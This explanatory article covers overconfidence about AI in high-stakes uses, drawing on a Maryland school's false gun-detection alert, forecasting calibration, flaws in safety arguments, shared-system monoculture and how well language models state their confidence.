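# Misplaced certainty about AI in high-stakes decisions, and how institutions can decide under uncertainty

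## What it means to be too certain about an AI system

Misplaced certainty about artificial intelligence is having more confidence than the evidence supports in a claim made by or about an AI system. The claim can be reassuring ("this model is safe to release") or alarming ("this boy has a gun"). People can be too certain, and so can institutions when they treat an open question as settled. AI systems can also be overconfident, assigning a high probability to a wrong answer. Research on the problem draws on the psychology of judgement, the statistics of forecasting, and a century-old argument in economics about which unknowns have a probability at all. Misplaced certainty matters most in medicine, policing, public administration and the release of powerful new models, where acting on a false belief or failing to act on a true one can do grave harm.

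An incident at a school in Maryland illustrates most of the problem. Baltimore County's public schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, to search security camera footage for objects resembling firearms. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, was eating Doritos with friends while waiting for a ride home from football practice. At 7:04 the software raised an alert. It had assigned a 90% probability to a gun, according to a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, which Matthews (2026) summarises alongside the official timeline in *What is Omnilalert?*. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and passed it on. By 7:06 safety officials had reviewed it, seen no threat and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who had opened the original message but missed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer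 who works with the school. That officer called the local precinct, and the first police arrived at 7:23. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that they pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him, finding a Doritos bag.

Both the company and the school district said afterwards that the technology had worked. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent says that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for humans to check. This is partly right, because a tool that flags possible threats will flag some false ones. The Baltimore Banner reported that the state's Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag alone, and that anyone who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could overlook the cancellation.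 But the confidence of the response rose between the first alert and the drawn guns, even though no new evidence of a weapon came in and the people responsible for judging the image had already found that it showed none.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is how strongly someone believes a claim. A forecaster states it as a number, and a doctor may express it with a word such as "probably". An organisation mostly shows it by acting without further checks. Sending armed officers, for example, shows confidence, whatever odds the people involved would have given.

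A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence should be true. We can learn almost nothing about whether the Kenwood software is calibrated from one false alarm at 90%, because even a perfectly calibrated detector would get one in ten of those alerts wrong. To judge its calibration, someone would have to collect all the alerts it scored near 90% and count how many involved real guns.

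The figures that the inspector general published come close to this but don't fully provide it. Omnilert's monitoring operation filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the students treat this as a false-positive rate above 99%. The figure doesn't support that because, as Matthews points out, some of those alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figure also doesn't separate alerts at 90% from alerts at lower scores. Still, a principal who had known it would have had good reason to call the safety office before calling the police.

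Being too certain is different from being wrong. A person can hold a false belief with no more confidence than the evidence warranted, or be right by luck while far too sure. This is why forecasters judge confidence over many claims. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let p be the probability a forecaster gave to a claim, and let o be 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. The penalty for that claim is (p − o)², and the score is the average penalty over all the claims. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst.

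Suppose a forecaster makes 100 claims and assigns each a 90% probability of being true, and 70 turn out to be true. Each true claim adds a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each false claim adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The first row of the table adds up these penalties, and the other rows change the stated probability or the share of claims that are true.

| Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | Penalty from hits | Penalty from misses | Brier score |
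|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 0.7 | 24.3 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70 | 6.3 | 14.7 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 70 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 90 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.09 |

With the same 70 hits, the forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 and the one who says 90% scores 0.25. Saying 50% every time would also score 0.25, so the second forecaster's excess confidence has cancelled out the benefit of their knowledge. If a fraction q of the claims is true and the forecaster always says p, the score equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what the forecaster says, and it is zero when p equals q, so the best policy is to state one's honest estimate. For the forecaster who says 90%, the first term is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the gap between the two scores. The last two rows show the same penalty for excess caution, since someone who is right 90 times in 100 but says only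 70% also scores 0.04 worse than if they had said 90%.

The score has limits that matter for AI. A forecaster who says 70% about everything may be perfectly calibrated without knowing which 30 out of 100 claims will fail, while someone who could identify those claims would score close to zero. The score also doesn't reflect consequences, so a missed gun and a false alarm affect it equally if the forecaster was equally far off in both.

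### Three errors under one name

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three mistakes that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against other people, as when a student thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief, whatever the belief is about. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

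These errors do not necessarily occur together. Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and paid them under a scoring rule, from the same family as the Brier score, that rewarded honest probabilities. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores, averaging 0.71 correct answers but believing they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they slightly underestimated their scores, averaging 8.86 but believing they had 8.64. Yet they tended to think they had done worse than others on the hard quizzes and better than others on the easy ones.

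Moore and Healy explain these errors without assuming that people are vain. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everybody else's, so they shift both estimates towards what they expected beforehand, and shift their estimate of others further. Someone who expected a middling score and takes a very hard quiz will guess a bit too high for herself and much too high for everyone else. A sensible reasoner with poor information would do roughly the same, so a wrong estimate of performance is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Overprecision is harder to excuse. In the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, changing how the question was put made overprecision larger or smaller but did not reverse it, and they admit that their theory does little to predict when it will occur.

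The same distinctions apply to judgements about AI. A developer that expects its model to solve 80% of a set of cases and sees it solve 60% has overestimated it. A hospital that assumes its diagnostic software is better than its radiologists, without having compared them, risks overplacement. An agency that announces an error rate of "between 1% and 2%" after a trial too small to support so narrow a range is overprecise, even if the true rate turns out to be 1.5%. Misplaced certainty is closest to overprecision. The distinction between overestimation and overprecision partly disappears when the confidence is about a single answer, as with the 90% on the Kenwood alert. Moore and Healy note that being too sure you got one particular question right is both errors at once.

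### Which unknowns have a probability

A figure of 90% looks the same whether it comes from a count of ten thousand similar cases or from someone's intuition. The economist Frank Knight built a theory of business on this difference in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory, when no group of past expansions is similar enough to give a useful rate. An insurer can turn risk into a predictable cost by pooling thousands of policies, but the manufacturer mostly can't do this.

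The share of false alarms among the thousands of gun alerts in one school district is an example of risk in Knight's sense. The district can count the false alarms, and next year's share should be similar if the cameras, the software and students' habits stay much the same. How people will use a new model with an ability no earlier model had is an example of uncertainty, because there are no past cases to count.

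Knight saw that people assign probabilities to one-off events anyway. A businessman estimates the outcome, then estimates the chance that his estimate is right, and acts on the second as much as on the first. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat that second number as an objective probability, and observed that people's confidence is largely independent of how good their judgement is. Forecasts of one-off events can still be scored because, as Knight pointed out, one can group the same person's judgements about different situations and see how often they are right. A Brier score over a hundred unrelated predictions measures the forecaster's accuracy in this way, which gives others some reason to trust or discount the next estimate. Knight also acknowledged that risk and uncertainty shade into each other, since cases are never wholly alike or wholly unique.

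More evidence reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. Knight imagined an urn of red and black balls. Somebody who has counted the balls still cannot say which colour will come out next, because the draw is random. Somebody who can look into the urn but not count the balls also does not know the mix, which counting would reveal. Statisticians call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Chance affects a chatbot that picks its words partly at random. It may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and a user who knew its exact error rate still could not tell from that rate whether a particular answer was right. A gun detector's error rate in poor evening light is a case of epistemic uncertainty if nobody has tested it in those conditions, and a few weeks of trials would narrow the estimate. The distinction matters in practice because an institution can reduce its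 ignorance by testing, but it still has to allow for a share of chance errors in whatever it does next.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of events or the value of the outcomes. For example, informed people disagree about whether rapid automation of scientific research by AI would leave the world safer in thirty years. They disagree about the mechanisms and the odds, and some would disagree about what counts as safer even if they could see the result. This goes further than the uncertainty Knight's manufacturer faced, because he knew that he wanted a profit. A single percentage mostly hides these disagreements, and decision theorists have devised rules for choosing that try to work without one.

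### What makes a use high-impact

Overconfidence about a film recommendation wastes an evening. A use of AI is high-impact when its errors involve some combination of severe harm, large scale, irreversibility and no real chance for the affected person to object. At Kenwood, the potential harm was severe because police pointed guns at Allen, who was sixteen. The scale was large because the district had the system in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024, and an alert whose cancellation was easy to miss on a phone was a hazard in every one of them. A shot could not have been undone, and even without one, The Baltimore Banner reported the month after the stop that Allen was in therapy and kept away from the benches where it happened. He also had no real chance to dispute how a computer had classified his hand while guns were pointed at him.

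A use can be high-impact without having all of these. A wrong cancer diagnosis is grave even though it affects one patient, who may well be able to ask for a second opinion. High-impact uses need better evidence and more checking, but the label alone is not a reason to reject a system, because people are also harmed when an institution goes without one or relies on it to catch every threat. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also had Omnilert's software, shot and killed sixteen-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. A student injured by the gunman has since sued, alleging that the system failed to detect the handgun and that the company had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has yet established those claims. But a school that assumes there is no gun because the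 system raised no alert can be as badly overconfident as one that takes an alert as proof of a gun.

### Four places where certainty goes wrong

Misplaced certainty is most obvious in the system's answers. Software can assign 90% confidence to answers that are right far less often than that, and a chatbot can state a guess as fact.

An institution can also be too certain in how it reads the system's answer. Even a well-calibrated 90% confidence is wrong in one case in ten, and staff can lose sight of that as they pass the message along, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers, the principal forwarded a screenshot of the original alert without verifying that the alert was still active. The screenshot did not show that the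 alert had been cancelled. District staff had corrected the software's mistake within two minutes, so the district could have kept the police away even without better software.

People can also be too certain about what a system's tests show. A detection rate from a vendor's trial is evidence about the cameras, lighting and objects in that trial. An institution needs separate evidence to know whether the rate holds for a bench outside a school on an October evening. The Nashville complaint is largely about this gap between trial conditions and actual use. The gap is wider for a general-purpose AI model, because people will use it for tasks that no tester thought of.

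Finally, institutions can be too certain about forecasts of what AI will be able to do and what will follow from using it. Baltimore County signed a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert that runs to 2027. A purchase like that rests on a prediction that spotting visible guns earlier will make schools safer. The prediction could be wrong even if every alert were correct, for instance if attackers kept their weapons hidden until the last moment or if the police could not arrive in time. Governments rely on similar predictions on a larger scale when they plan around a date by which AI will do some job as well as people, or around the number of workers it will displace.

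## Why misplaced certainty costs more when the stakes are high

Underestimating a risk by a factor of twenty does little harm when a failure would be minor, but can be ruinous when a failure would be severe. Suppose that using an AI tool brings 1 unit of benefit and that a failure does 1,000 units of harm. If the chance of failure is p, the expected harm is 1,000 × p, so using the tool is worthwhile only when p is below 1 in 1,000. In general, the threshold is the benefit divided by the harm a failure would do.

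A hospital might put a tool's chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 500. If each use brings 1 unit of benefit and a failure does 10 units of harm, the tool is worth using as long as the chance of failure is below 1 in 10. Both figures are far below that, so the hospital should use the tool either way. If a failure does 1,000 units of harm, the threshold drops to 1 in 1,000, which is above the estimate but below the true figure. The hospital then expects to gain 0.9 units per use but loses 1 on average.

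High stakes also make misplaced certainty harder to notice. If a weather forecaster says 90% too often, you can tell from a few months of records. Checking a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 the same way takes tens of thousands of cases, and an institution adopting a new system rarely has that many. It has to rely on an argument that failures will be rare, for instance that the test cases resembled the real ones and that the system will keep behaving as it did in the tests.

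### An estimate depends on its argument

A report that puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 is really giving the chance of failure if its own reasoning holds. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for rare disasters. Let X mean that the system fails, and A that the argument for its safety is sound. A failure must come either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

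P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the chance of failure given that the argument is sound, we get

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of X assuming that the report's argument, A, is sound. It can allow for errors in parts of that argument, but not fully for the chance that the whole argument is wrong, because that would require a second argument about the first.

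Take the tool with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, and a report that estimates its chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of failure if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.000099 + 0.002 ≈ 0.0021.

That is 21 times the reported figure. The expected loss from using the tool is now 2.1 against a benefit of 1, so the decision reverses. With these numbers, using the tool is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is below about 0.45%. Even if the reported figure had been 1 in a million, the total would still be about 0.002, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

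The effect is large only when the reported figure is extreme. Ord and colleagues note that for a middling risk, the correction might be from 10% to 10.001%. The correction can also lower an estimate. If someone claims to have shown that a system is 99.9% certain to cause a disaster, allowing for a possible mistake brings the figure down.

### How often arguments turn out to be flawed

To estimate how often scientific arguments fail, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. They cite Cokol and colleagues, who found in 2007 that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Cokol's group also estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that range is a lower bound on the share of seriously flawed papers, since a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted.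 Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, told a US congressional hearing in April 2026 that retractions still take too long and happen too rarely.

Simple mistakes are common even when lives are at stake. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1–2% of doses are wrong. Risk assessors are probably better at arithmetic than busy ward staff and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in each simple calculation.

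More recently, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as invalid derivations and wrong calculations, in 2,500 AI papers from two leading conferences and a journal. Depending on the venue, GPT-5 flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of the papers. People reviewed 316 of its flags, both serious and minor, and confirmed 263. When the researchers planted 90 errors in their own papers, GPT-5 caught 60%, so it probably missed many real errors too.

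Bianchi and colleagues count a mistake as substantive if it could change some result, alter how readers interpret the findings or seriously confuse them. A paper's main claim can be correct despite such mistakes, so it doesn't follow that a third of AI papers reach false conclusions. The true rate of serious flaws is higher than the retraction rate and probably lower than the checker's rate. Still, the 1% in the worked example doesn't look especially pessimistic.

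Ord and colleagues separate an argument into its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations, and give examples of failure in each. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had a good theory but left lithium-7's contribution out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

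The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, provides the example closest to a modern safety assessment. Some people feared that it might create a clump of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth. A 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps, and if each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The analysis did have a gap. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies that cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is, so our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems.

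Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and found an even lower bound, less than 1 in a trillion per year. So the original reasoning was flawed, but its conclusion was probably right. The formula must therefore include P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, as well as the chance that it fails.

### The flaw probabilities are guesses too

One could object that nobody knows these probabilities. The 1% and the 20% in the worked example are invented, and it seems odd to correct a careful estimate with two careless ones. The table shows how much this matters by giving the overall chance of failure per 10,000 uses for different values of both guesses, with the reported risk held at 1 in 10,000. Use is worthwhile when the figure is below 10.

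| Chance of a flaw | 1% chance of failure if flawed | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 21 | 51 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 26 | 101 | 251 |

The decision often stays the same even when the guesses change a lot. Someone who thinks the chance of a flaw is about 0.1% should use the tool whichever column is right. Someone who thinks it is 5% should refuse unless failure would be very unlikely even if the argument is wrong. In the middle row, the decision depends on how likely failure is if the argument is wrong, so the institution should investigate that. Taking the report's figure at face value is also a guess, because it assumes that the chance of a flaw is zero.

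Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own paper. Suppose a report estimates a risk at 1 in a billion and their method raises the estimate to 1 in a million. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate should stand, the overall figure is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's estimate.

The method is harder to apply when nobody has any basis for estimating one of the numbers. For the Large Hadron Collider, the much larger accelerator near Geneva, the feared disaster was a black hole that would consume the Earth and its 6.5 billion people. Ord and colleagues calculated that even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. They knew of no argument for so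 low a figure, and said that the safety report should not be the last word. But they had no argument for a higher figure either, and the limit of 1,000 was only an illustration. The calculation shows what a complete safety argument would have to supply, but it does not show that the machine was too dangerous to switch on.

Several independent arguments are much safer than one. Physicists kept changing their reasons for confidence that black holes made in a collider wouldn't be a danger. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that in 1999 they gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Geneva collider might. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, then argued that any black holes would evaporate, until a pioneer of the theory behind that claim questioned it in 2004. The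 final argument, from 2008, was that black holes should evaporate, and that if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have been dangerous long ago. If both claims were wrong, the survival of certain dense stars would still rule out the fast-growing kind. Johnson thinks physicists might have been looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. That is possible, but an argument that fails only if all its parts are wrong is stronger than any one part, provided that the parts don't share the same mistake.

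### When everyone relies on the same system

Errors can coincide across institutions as well as within an argument. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different AI tool, and each tool has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. On average, five hospitals will have a flawed tool. If all 100 use the same tool, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that every hospital has a flawed tool and a 95% chance that none does.

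| | 100 separate tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals with a flaw | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none has a flaw | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 do | 1.1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 do | practically zero | 5% |

The shared tool is far more likely to cause no trouble. If harm only added up across hospitals, the two arrangements would be equally good. The worst case matters because harm often grows faster than the number of failures. A hospital in difficulty can send patients to its neighbours or borrow their staff, but not if the neighbours have the same problem. A flaw is also harder to spot when there are no results from a different tool to compare against.

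American hospitals rely on common suppliers. In 2024, 71% of them used predictive AI integrated with their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to the federal Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* adds that 80% used models from the company that supplies their record system. A supplier can sell many models, so these figures don't show how many hospitals would share a particular flaw.

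A flaw in one supplier's ordinary software can disrupt many hospitals at once. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues, who had been scanning hospitals' internet connections to detect cyberattacks, found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring foetuses. The internet scans could not measure harm to patients, and the cause was a programming error rather than an AI system's mistake. But an AI tool that many hospitals receive from one supplier could spread a flaw in the same way.

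Sharing a system can lower the quality of decisions even when the system doesn't fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people on average if both relied on their own recruiters. This is because a second firm using the algorithm takes the runner-up from a list that may already have misled the first, while a separate ranking would add new information. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough,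 so the risk comes from modest improvements that everyone adopts.

Real hiring data fit part of this picture. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% received a negative recommendation every time, more than independent decisions would produce. An earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms gave results consistent with independence, but the jobs and applicants in the two studies were quite different. Bommasani and colleagues also did not test whether the vendor's scores predict job performance. Some of the people it rejected every time may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs, so the matching rejections were not necessarily all errors.

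Institutions that buy AI models from different companies may still get many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some answers may have leaked into the training data.

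A second opinion adds less when its errors correlate with those of the first. A group of n equally good forecasters whose errors correlate at ρ is equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of the same model correlated at about 0.68, which makes ten copies equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy. A hospital that asks a second copy of a model to check the first should expect similarly little improvement.

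It is uncertain how much of this agreement comes from the models' similarity. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that some questions are hard for everyone, so even unrelated models would tend to fail on the same ones. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement vanished, and in places it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question can look hard just because the models share a mistake. They could not tell whether similarity or difficulty explained the agreement. Both are equally bad for a hospital that needs a backup, because the backup fails when the main system does. But the remedy depends on the cause, since buying from another supplier helps only if the supplier is part of the problem.

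Raghavan now takes a milder view of the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared hiring algorithm need not leave more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same. Human recruiters share biases too, so hiring decisions would not be fully independent even without a shared system. A single system could also combine many separate assessments. In their simulations, such a combined system chose better candidates than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives an upper limit on how much a hiring market can lose, and concludes that the danger to overall welfare does not seem grave.

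In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest models from several companies. These models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, but their accuracy more than made up for it. These results are good reasons not to reject shared systems in general, but they carry less weight in medicine or policing, where the number of failures isn't fixed by a limited number of places, as it is in hiring. If a shared tool misses a disease in one patient, that doesn't open a place for another patient, as rejecting a job applicant does for another applicant.

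### Losing the chance to correct a mistake

The harm from misplaced certainty also depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that brings 1 unit of benefit a month if it works and does 50 units of harm a month if it has a hidden flaw. The chance of a flaw is 5%. Over ten years, the expected benefit is 0.95 × 120 = 114. If the hospital would notice a flaw and switch the tool off after two months, the expected harm is only 0.05 × 100 = 5. If it couldn't switch the tool off, the expected harm would be 0.05 × 6,000 = 300. Adopting the tool is sensible in the first case but reckless in the second, even though the chance of a flaw is the same.

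Some harms, such as a death or a police shooting, cannot be undone. Some decisions become hard to reverse because of what people do afterwards. A hospital may let its old procedure lapse and lose the staff who knew how to run it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies people have made.

A decision can also be reversible but slow to undo. After the CrowdStrike failure, technicians had to repair each affected computer by hand. Tully and colleagues found that 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, while about 8% were down for more than two days. Before adopting a system, an institution should therefore ask how it would discover a flaw and how long it would take to withdraw the system. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and it can justify paying more for a system that is easy to withdraw.

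### Would this reasoning forbid dropping a pencil?

A tiny chance of an enormous loss should count against an action only to the extent that the action makes the loss more likely than the alternative would. Without this comparison, a tiny chance would seem to be enough to rule out any action, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that dropping it won't somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

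Critics of the Geneva collider pointed to published physics on which this particular machine might produce black holes. Defenders answered with a version of the objection. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told The New York Times that there was a minuscule probability that the machine "might make dragons that might eat us up", since quantum mechanics gives almost any event some chance of happening. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics were not relying on the general strangeness of quantum mechanics. One could dismiss the link between smoking and cancer in the same way, by saying that a cigarette also has some quantum chance of turning into dynamite.

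This reply works for the pencil, but people will disagree about which mechanisms are plausible enough to count. Many decisions about AI also involve plausible mechanisms on both sides. A diagnostic tool may miss cancers because its training data came from a different population, and a hospital without the tool may miss them because its radiologists are tired. The remote possibilities don't cancel out here, so the hospital has to compare the two risks.

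### What too much doubt costs

Suppose 10,000 tools each bring 1 unit of benefit. Each has a true 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and a failure does 1,000 units of harm. Using them all brings 10,000 units of benefit and, on average, one failure. A regulator who refuses them all because any of them could fail disastrously prevents that failure but gives up an average net gain of 9,000 units.

Misjudging the risk of an AI tool can lead to deaths. Suppose a tool for reading scans would save 50 lives a year across a group of hospitals if it works, but would cause 100 deaths before anyone withdrew it if it had a hidden flaw. If the evidence supports a 2% chance of a flaw, the expected result in the first year is 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47 lives saved. A regulator who puts the chance at 40% will calculate 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, a loss of 10 lives, and reject the tool. The refusal is reasonable given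 that belief, but the belief is wrong, and on average 47 more people die that year as a result. The regulator may never discover the mistake, because nobody can identify the patients whom an unused tool would have saved. If the regulator had approved the tool and it had failed, people could have identified its victims, and there would probably have been an inquiry.

Further checking can be better than either using a doubtful tool or refusing it. In the worked example with a 1% chance of a flaw, the tool had an expected cost of 2.1 and a benefit of 1. Suppose an independent team could check the safety argument at a cost of 0.1, and a tool that passed would have only a 0.1% chance of a flaw. Its overall chance of failure would fall to about 0.0003 and its expected cost to 0.3, leaving an expected gain of about 0.6 after subtracting the cost of the check. Refusing the tool would gain nothing,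 and using it unchecked would mean an expected loss of 1.1.

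## How confident an AI system sounds and how often it is right

A hospital can't check every answer an AI tool gives, so it may want to check the ones with the lowest confidence. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, "confidence" can mean the probability the model assigns to its words, the confidence level it gives when asked, or the confidence a reader infers from the answer. These can differ widely for the same answer.

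### Word probabilities, stated confidence and the reader's impression

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and picking one. After "The capital of Australia is", it might assign 90% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney". These probabilities are predictions about text, and they can be a poor guide to whether a statement is true. For example, if a correct answer can be worded in ten ways, each wording may have a low probability. The problem mostly disappears in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter and researchers can compare its probability with how often the model is right.

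A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. After this stage its probabilities are often well calibrated, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Training imposes a penalty of −log p for each word, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that was systematically too sure could lower its total penalty by reducing its high probabilities, so training tends to remove that error. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, reward whole answers, which doesn't have the same effect. In OpenAI's 2023 tests, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

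When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, the reply is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model to imitate how people sound when they are sure or unsure, but not how often those people are right. Consistent with this, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tend to state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities these models assign to the words they generate are much better than their stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

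Readers form their own impression of how confident an AI system is, whatever probabilities the model assigns to its answers. A made-up "30 September" sounds more certain than "sometime in autumn", although the exact date is much less likely to be right.

### How accurate stated confidence is

The best recent models can state useful probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were spatial puzzles or exact calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and saying 25% every time would give a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini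 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, which scored 0.367.

The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so a model can score well just by getting many answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had said 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its probabilities must have carried some information about which answers were wrong. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time but got almost the same score, so the volunteer's probabilities were more informative than Gemini's, though this is only one person. The better models were also somewhat underconfident on the nearly unknowable questions, where they tended to say 25% but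 were right more often than that.

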